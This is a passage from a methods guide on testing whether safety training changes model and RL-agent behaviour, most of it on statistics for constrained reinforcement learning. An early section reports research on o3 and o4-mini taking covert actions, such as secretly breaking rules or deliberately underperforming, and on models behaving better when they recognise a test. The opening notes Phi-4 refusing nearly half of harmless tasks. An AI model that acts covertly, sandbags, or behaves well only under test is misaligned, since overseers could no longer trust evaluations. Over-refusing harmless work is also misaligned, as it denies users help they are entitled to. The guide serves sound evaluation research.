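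MOSAIC had opposite effects on Phi-4 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Before MOSAIC, Phi-4 refused nearly half of the harmless tasks. The method made it much more useful but slightly less safe, raising its harm score from 0.06 to 0.09. Qwen3-4B-Thinking refused more harmful and harmless tasks alike, and became worse at telling them apart.

These results don't isolate the effect of the training. Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o the framework, with its safety check and refusal tool, but did not train it, and its behaviour changed more than that of any model they trained. The other three models received both the framework and the training, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A fairer baseline would be each model using the framework before this training.

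### Covert actions and awareness of tests

The studies so far measure what a model does in tests. Test results are a weaker guide to how the model behaves elsewhere if it can detect that it is being tested. This concern is greatest when the training is meant to stop deception.

Apollo Research and OpenAI (2025) studied training against scheming in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers didn't intend. As a measurable proxy, they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. The policy here prohibited covert actions and deception.

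The 26 evaluations of o3 and o4-mini covered more than 180 environments and differed substantially from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. At o3's new rate, about 40 of every 10,000 such tasks would still include covert actions.

Each comparison is between a model and a further trained version of itself, so differences in architecture or original training can't explain the fall in covert actions. However, the written policy, the new examples and the additional reinforcement learning all changed together, so the comparisons can't separate their effects. Awareness of being tested also rose, and the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test of their alignment. When the researchers altered that reasoning, more awareness led to fewer covert actions, and less awareness led to more. They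 therefore couldn't rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model acts covertly in 10% of the tasks that it takes to be real and never in those that it recognises as tests:

| | Tests recognised | Covert actions measured | Covert actions in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 8% | 10% |
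| After training | 90% | 1% | 10% |

The measured rate falls by seven eighths, although the model behaves no better in real use. The experiment shows only that a low rate in tests can occur with or without better behavior in real use. It does not show that o3's rate fell without such an improvement.

Counting how often a model mentions a test could miss cases where it recognises one without saying so. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore separates recognising a test from writing about it and from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for unspoken recognition by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the classifier scored a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen prompt from ordinary use more than 70% of the time, compared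 with 50% for guessing. The models therefore represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, but this alone doesn't show that they act on it.

Directly changing a model's internal signals of evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that it is being tested, can sometimes change its behavior. A paper on neuron-level intervention cites earlier work in which such changes altered how often a model complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models from seven families, also found that these signals could be manipulated. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness was measured.

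Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, which probably affects some of the earlier results more than others. Prompts from real ChatGPT users, like those in the safe-completion experiments, contain fewer signs of a test than an artificial computer task with a planted trap. A comparison between two models is also more reliable than a rate from one model if both recognise tests equally often, but safety training can change how often a model recognises them.

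## How to test whether the constraint changed the behaviour

A better test starts with written predictions that the results could contradict. Any two trained policies differ somewhere, so anyone who compares them before making predictions will find some explanation for the differences. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish scientific studies, which test falsifiable hypotheses and control for other explanations, from demonstrations of what a system can do. They want experiments to uncover an algorithm's properties rather than show that it is good.

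### Predictions that could fail

Adding a constraint should change nothing if a policy trained without it already meets the cost budget. *CRAX* includes two tasks on which PPO, trained without the constraint, met the budget of 25. In the first, a two-legged walker has to step between hazards. PPO had a return of 8,262 and a cost of 15.0, and PPO-Lagrangian had 8,974 and 16.6, which is consistent with the prediction. In the second, a humanoid has to move forward under a low ceiling. PPO had a return of 5,230 and a cost of 20.2. Contrary to the prediction, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 47% lower, at 2,793, and its cost was 6.4.

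All six constrained methods earned less reward than PPO on the humanoid task, although none exceeded the budget during training. One possible cause is that these algorithms adjust λ using a per-step cost limit of 25/1,000 = 0.025. If a humanoid falls after 100 steps with a total cost of 5, its cost per step is 0.05, so λ would rise even though the episode used only a fifth of its budget.

If the budget d binds, the cost should end close to d, which is 25 here. On the easiest level of a task with goals and hazards, PPO had a cost of 100.4 and PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 24.9. On the next level, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was only 7.3 and its return was 16.7. FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, had a cost of 24.6 and a return of 73.3, so PPO-Lagrangian was giving up reward unnecessarily. A cost of 7.3 would have met a prediction of "at most 25", so it is better to predict a range, such as 20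 to 25.

In theory, each further cut of the same size in the budget loses at least as much return as the last. In the *CRAX* experiments with PPO-Lagrangian, tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost far more return than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained.

A constrained robot should take detours only where a hazard is in its way. *CRAX* shows the paths from one episode, in which PPO drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained policy drove round most of the hazards and reached 31. To check whether the constrained robot also takes detours when its way is clear, a tester can sort trips by whether the straight line from the robot to its goal crosses a hazard. If it wanders on clear trips too, it is clumsy or cautious in general.

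### Four controls

The reward-only baseline shows the total change, and a run with a very loose budget splits that change into two parts:

constrained − reward-only = (constrained − loose budget) + (loose budget − reward-only)

The first bracket is the effect of the limit, and the second is the effect of the components that the algorithm adds, such as a second network that estimates costs. If an episode has 1,000 steps and each step costs at most 1, a budget of 1,000 can never bind, but the tester should still check that λ stayed at zero. On the humanoid task, a run with such a budget would have shown whether the loss of return came from λ or from something else.

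A fixed-penalty run, tuned to the same average cost, shows whether the budget did anything that a fine would not.

The fourth control is an earlier checkpoint of the reward-only policy with the same return as the constrained one. Suppose a constrained robot makes 70 deliveries with 10 collisions, while the final reward-only robot makes 100 with 40. If an earlier reward-only checkpoint made 70 deliveries with 28 collisions, making fewer deliveries explains only part of the drop from 40 collisions to 10. If that checkpoint had only 10 collisions, the constraint may just have slowed learning. This control can make the constraint look more effective than it is, because a half-trained robot may hit things through lack of skill, so the tester should also check how well both robots drive on clear trips.

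### Equal tuning and equal tests

The constrained and unconstrained algorithms need the same search over their shared settings before their returns are compared. On the easiest box-pushing task in *CRAX*, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 59% lower than PPO's (26.6 against 64.5). In a separate, shorter experiment, lowering the PPO clip, which limits changes in action probabilities, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return to 81.2, while its safety cost stayed near 25. Comparing that tuned result with untuned PPO would suggest that the constraint increases the return by a quarter. *CRAX* does not report PPO's return at the lower clip, so neither comparison isolates the constraint's effect.

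Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing settings in one set of runs and comparing algorithms in another, with new seeds, because the best of many noisy results is partly luck. They also advise checking whether the best value lies at the edge of the range tried. Here the best clip value, 0.1, was the lowest one tried, so a lower value might do better.

Each method should train for the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes. Patterson and colleagues point out that an agent with longer episodes would otherwise get more experience. A robot that takes detours could gain an advantage this way.

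The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends freezing the policy, running several episodes for each scenario and seed, and keeping the raw record of every episode. It also recommends switching off random exploration unless the tester is studying random behaviour, which is usually the case with a constrained policy. Without randomness, the delivery robot with a budget of 0.1 would take the long route on every test trip and appear perfectly safe.

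The tester should start both policies from the same states, with the same layouts and goals. If the system has a safety filter, the tester should run the system with and without it. If the policies are language models, the tester should also check whether both recognise equally often that they are being tested.

The rule for choosing a checkpoint also has to be the same for the constrained and unconstrained policies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) compared algorithms on 26 Atari games and found that reporting the best score during training, instead of the final score, changed the results by more than the real difference between algorithms.

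### The training run as the unit of evidence

A claim about a constraint is about the policies that a training method tends to produce, so each training run is one observation, no matter how many test episodes the trained policy then runs. Patterson and colleagues compare an algorithm to a subspecies of rat and a trained agent to a single rat. Timing one rat through a maze 1,000 times would reveal little about the subspecies.

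In *RE-0* (2026), a study of models that write control code for robots, the original model succeeded in 34 of 50 episodes on a task called "spill", and the trained model succeeded in all 50. A test that treats the 100 episodes as independent gives a p-value below 0.00001, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if training had no effect. But two more training runs with the same data and settings produced models that succeeded in only 33 of 50 episodes each.

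Some measurements need only one seed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, accepts a single seed when the variation within one run is small enough to bound the result, but not for claims about differences due to training.

Comparing reward-only runs with each other shows how much policies differ when neither has a constraint. Five reward-only runs form ten such pairs, and matching each of them with each of five constrained runs gives 25 mixed pairs. Suppose the average distance between state-visitation distributions is 0.20 for the reward-only pairs. An average of 0.22 for the mixed pairs would suggest that the constraint changed little, and 0.45 would suggest that it changed a lot. The tester should also measure the distances between constrained runs, because a constraint can make the trained policies vary more without shifting them in any particular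 direction.

#### Permutation tests

A permutation test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the constraint had no effect. Suppose a tester has three constrained runs and three reward-only runs, and every constrained run has a lower cost than every reward-only run. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs to label "constrained", all equally likely if the constraint had no effect. Only the true labelling and the one that swaps the two groups give a difference this large, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.1. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with three runs per group.

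| Runs per group | Ways to assign the labels | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment, so this test could not reach the usual threshold of 0.05 in any single environment, however large the difference. Their evidence comes from averages over 18 environments. They recommend a subset of six for researchers with less computing power. Nine seeds on each of those six would take 54 runs, the same number as three seeds on all 18.

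Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per group. In their simulations, the test gave too many false positives when groups had fewer than five runs, even if both groups came from the same distribution. In that case, an exact test, which lists every labelling and counts ties, cannot give false positives more often than its significance level allows. Colas et al. used random relabellings, so the problem probably lies in that approximation.

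Their warning still matters when two groups have the same average but different spreads, because the difference in spread may give the test a low p-value. That result is correct if the question is whether the constraint changed behaviour at all, but it would be a mistake to report it as a change in average cost.

Five runs per group give a p-value of 0.008 only if the two groups' results don't overlap. Colas and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of one standard deviation 80% of the time requires close to 20 runs per group, and detecting half a standard deviation requires more than 50. A binding budget can change the cost by many standard deviations, so five runs may be plenty to detect a change in cost but far too few to detect a change in return.

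Some researchers pair runs by random seed. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same 50 seeds for every method and averages the 50 paired differences. Pairing reduces noise if runs with the same seed tend to give similar results, but it leaves fewer ways to relabel the runs in a permutation test. With five pairs, the test can swap labels only within each pair, so there are 2⁵ = 32 labellings and the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

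### How large was the change?

A p-value doesn't show the size of a change. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the difference, and avoiding verdicts of "significant" and "not significant". They compute the interval with the bootstrap:

1. Draw runs at random from those available, allowing repeats, until there are as many as before. If there are several tasks, do this separately for each one.
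2. Recalculate the difference between the methods.
3. Repeat thousands of times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

On the 26 Atari games, intervals from three runs per game were too narrow, but intervals from ten runs per game (260 scores in total) worked well. For a single task, Colas and colleagues advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs. With five runs on one task, it is more honest to print all five values beside any interval.

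*How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of language-model agents, adds a second level to the bootstrap by first drawing training seeds and then drawing test items within each seed. Drawing only test items would make the interval too narrow, because every outcome from one seed comes from the same trained model. The paper used three seeds and describes its intervals as approximate. It gives more weight to its method having come out ahead in all nine combinations of seed and environment. If each combination were an independent coin toss, all nine results would fall in the same direction about 0.4% of the time.

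Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores so that a few extreme runs can't dominate. That is sensible for return but dangerous for cost, because it leaves out the runs with the highest costs, which matter most. If six runs have a cost of 20 and two have a cost of 300, the interquartile mean is 20 and the ordinary mean is 90.

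*CRAX* gives a rough idea of how many runs are enough. It trained eight methods with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. A narrow interval from three seeds is not good evidence that three are enough. On two tasks, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree.

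### Rare harms

Suppose a policy completes 300 independent test episodes without a serious accident. If its true accident rate were 1%, this would happen with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of one accident in 200 episodes. In general, n episodes without an accident rule out rates above about 3/n at the same confidence level. Eckel and colleagues tested each final policy for 100 episodes, which could rule out only rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without an accident.

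The episodes also have to be independent, because running 300 episodes on the same layout with a policy that hardly varies gives little more information than running one.

This bound covers one trained policy, and the next training run may produce a worse policy. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* gives a bound for training runs. If an outcome appears in none of 50 runs, the 95% interval for its probability in a new run still extends to 7.1%.

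Comparing two small accident counts is even harder. Suppose the reward-only policy has three accidents in 300 episodes and the constrained policy has none in the same number. If both policies were equally dangerous, all three accidents would happen under the same policy about a quarter of the time. With six accidents against none, that probability drops to about 3%.

#### Searching for failures

A tester can find rare failures faster by starting episodes beside hazards, at high speed, or in states where the two policies disagree. A program can also search for layouts that maximise the cost signal. A single failure disproves the claim that a policy never fails. The tester should search separately against each policy, with the same effort. If the constrained policy is tested only on layouts that made the reward-only policy fail, it will look better than it is, because nobody has searched for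 its own weaknesses.

The share of failures in a targeted search is not an accident rate, because the tester chose the difficult cases. To convert it, the tester needs to know how often those cases arise in ordinary use:

accident rate from these cases = how often they arise × how often they end in an accident

A test should measure how often the cases arise under each policy, because a constrained policy may avoid them. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two policies act identically except in two rarely visited states, and each policy makes the better choice in one of them. Exploring only those two states is an efficient way to learn the rewards there, but it can't show which policy is better overall, because that depends on how often each state comes up.

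### Claims of no difference

An equivalence test can test the prediction that a slack budget changes nothing. A high p-value from an ordinary significance test doesn't show that two methods are the same, as Agarwal and colleagues stress, because there may have been too few runs to detect a difference. An equivalence test assumes that the methods differ unless the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, the tester chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, such as 5% of the return. The methods count as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% chance of error.

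| 90% interval for the change in return | Conclusion with a margin of 5% |
|---|---|
| −2% to +3% | Equivalent |
| −9% to −6% | A loss larger than the margin |
| −12% to +10% | Too few runs to tell |

On the walker task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 9% higher than PPO's, but the intervals extended about 30% in each direction even with ten seeds. The result is therefore compatible with no change in return, but it does not establish that the two returns are within 5% of each other.

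### A worked comparison

All numbers in this example are invented. A robot delivers parcels in a warehouse, with 1,000 steps per episode and a cost of 1 for each step in a hazard. Before training, the tester writes down these predictions:

- With a budget of 25, the average cost will be between 20 and 30.
- With a budget of 1,000, deliveries will differ from the reward-only runs by less than 1.5 per episode.
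- On clear trips, the constrained and reward-only robots will take equally long paths, to within 5% of the straight-line distance.

The tester trains five runs of each method and tests all of them from the same 500 starting states. The values for each run are sorted from lowest to highest:

| Training | Deliveries per episode | Average | Cost per episode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 28, 29, 30, 31, 32 | 30 | 92, 95, 98, 105, 110 | 100 |
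| Budget of 25 | 25, 25, 26, 27, 27 | 26 | 21, 22, 24, 26, 27 | 24 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 27, 28, 29, 30, 31 | 29 | 90, 93, 97, 104, 106 | 98 |
| Fixed penalty | 20, 21, 22, 28, 29 | 24 | 0, 1, 2, 58, 59 | 24 |
| Reward only, earlier checkpoints | 26, 26, 26, 26, 26 | 26 | 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 | 90 |

The constrained runs' average cost of 24 is within the predicted range. Every constrained run had a lower cost than every reward-only run (p = 0.008), so the method clearly reduces cost. But five runs aren't enough to show that it keeps the average within 25, because the 95% interval for the average is about 21 to 27.

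Deliveries fell from 30 to 26, again without overlap. The runs with a budget of 1,000 averaged 29, one fewer than the reward-only runs. Relabelling those ten runs gives a p-value of 0.44, so there is no good evidence that the machinery matters. The 90% interval runs from 2.9 fewer deliveries to 0.9 more, which goes outside the margin of 1.5, so there is no good evidence of equivalence either. With 20 runs per group and the same spread, the interval would extend about 0.8 on either side of the measured difference, which would establish equivalence if that difference shrank to half a delivery.

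Earlier checkpoints of the reward-only robot made as many deliveries as the constrained runs but had nearly four times the cost, so the constrained robot is not just a less capable version of the reward-only one. The adjustable λ kept every constrained run near the cost budget of 25. The fixed penalty matched the constrained runs' average cost, but three of its runs were extremely cautious and the other two went far over budget.

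The tester then divides the length of each trip by the straight-line distance:

| Trips | Reward only | Budget of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Hazard in the way | 1.05 | 1.35 |

On clear trips, the 90% interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.03, inside the margin of 0.05, so the constrained robot takes detours only when a hazard is in the way. If half of all trips have a hazard in the way, its average trip is 15% longer. That alone would reduce deliveries from 30 to about 26, so the machinery accounts for little of the drop.

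Hitting a person is too rare to show up in these averages. One constrained policy drives another 300 independent episodes without hitting anyone, which puts the rate below about 1%. The tester then starts it 200 times in narrow aisles with a person ahead, and it hits the person in 10 of those runs (5%). With this policy, that situation comes up in 2% of ordinary episodes, so the estimated rate is about one such accident per 1,000 episodes. At that rate, 300 episodes would probably include no accidents.

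A tester can set out the whole plan in a table before training starts:

| Predicted difference | Measure | Control | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None under a slack budget | Return and cost | Reward-only runs | A difference larger than the agreed margin |
| Cost close to d under a binding budget | Average cost, with every run shown | Reward-only runs, to confirm that the budget binds | Cost well above or well below d |
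| Detours only where a hazard is in the way | Path length on clear and blocked trips | Reward-only runs from the same starting states | Longer paths on clear trips too |
| None from the added machinery | Return, cost and λ | Constrained runs with a budget too loose to bind | A difference from the reward-only runs beyond the margin |
| Costs closer to d in each run than under a fine | Spread of cost across runs | Fixed-penalty runs with the same average cost | The same spread under the fixed penalty |
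| Greater safety at equal ability | Cost at equal return | Earlier reward-only checkpoints | The same cost at the same return |
| Fewer serious accidents | Accident rate with an upper bound, and a targeted search | Reward-only runs, searched with equal effort | An equal or higher accident rate |
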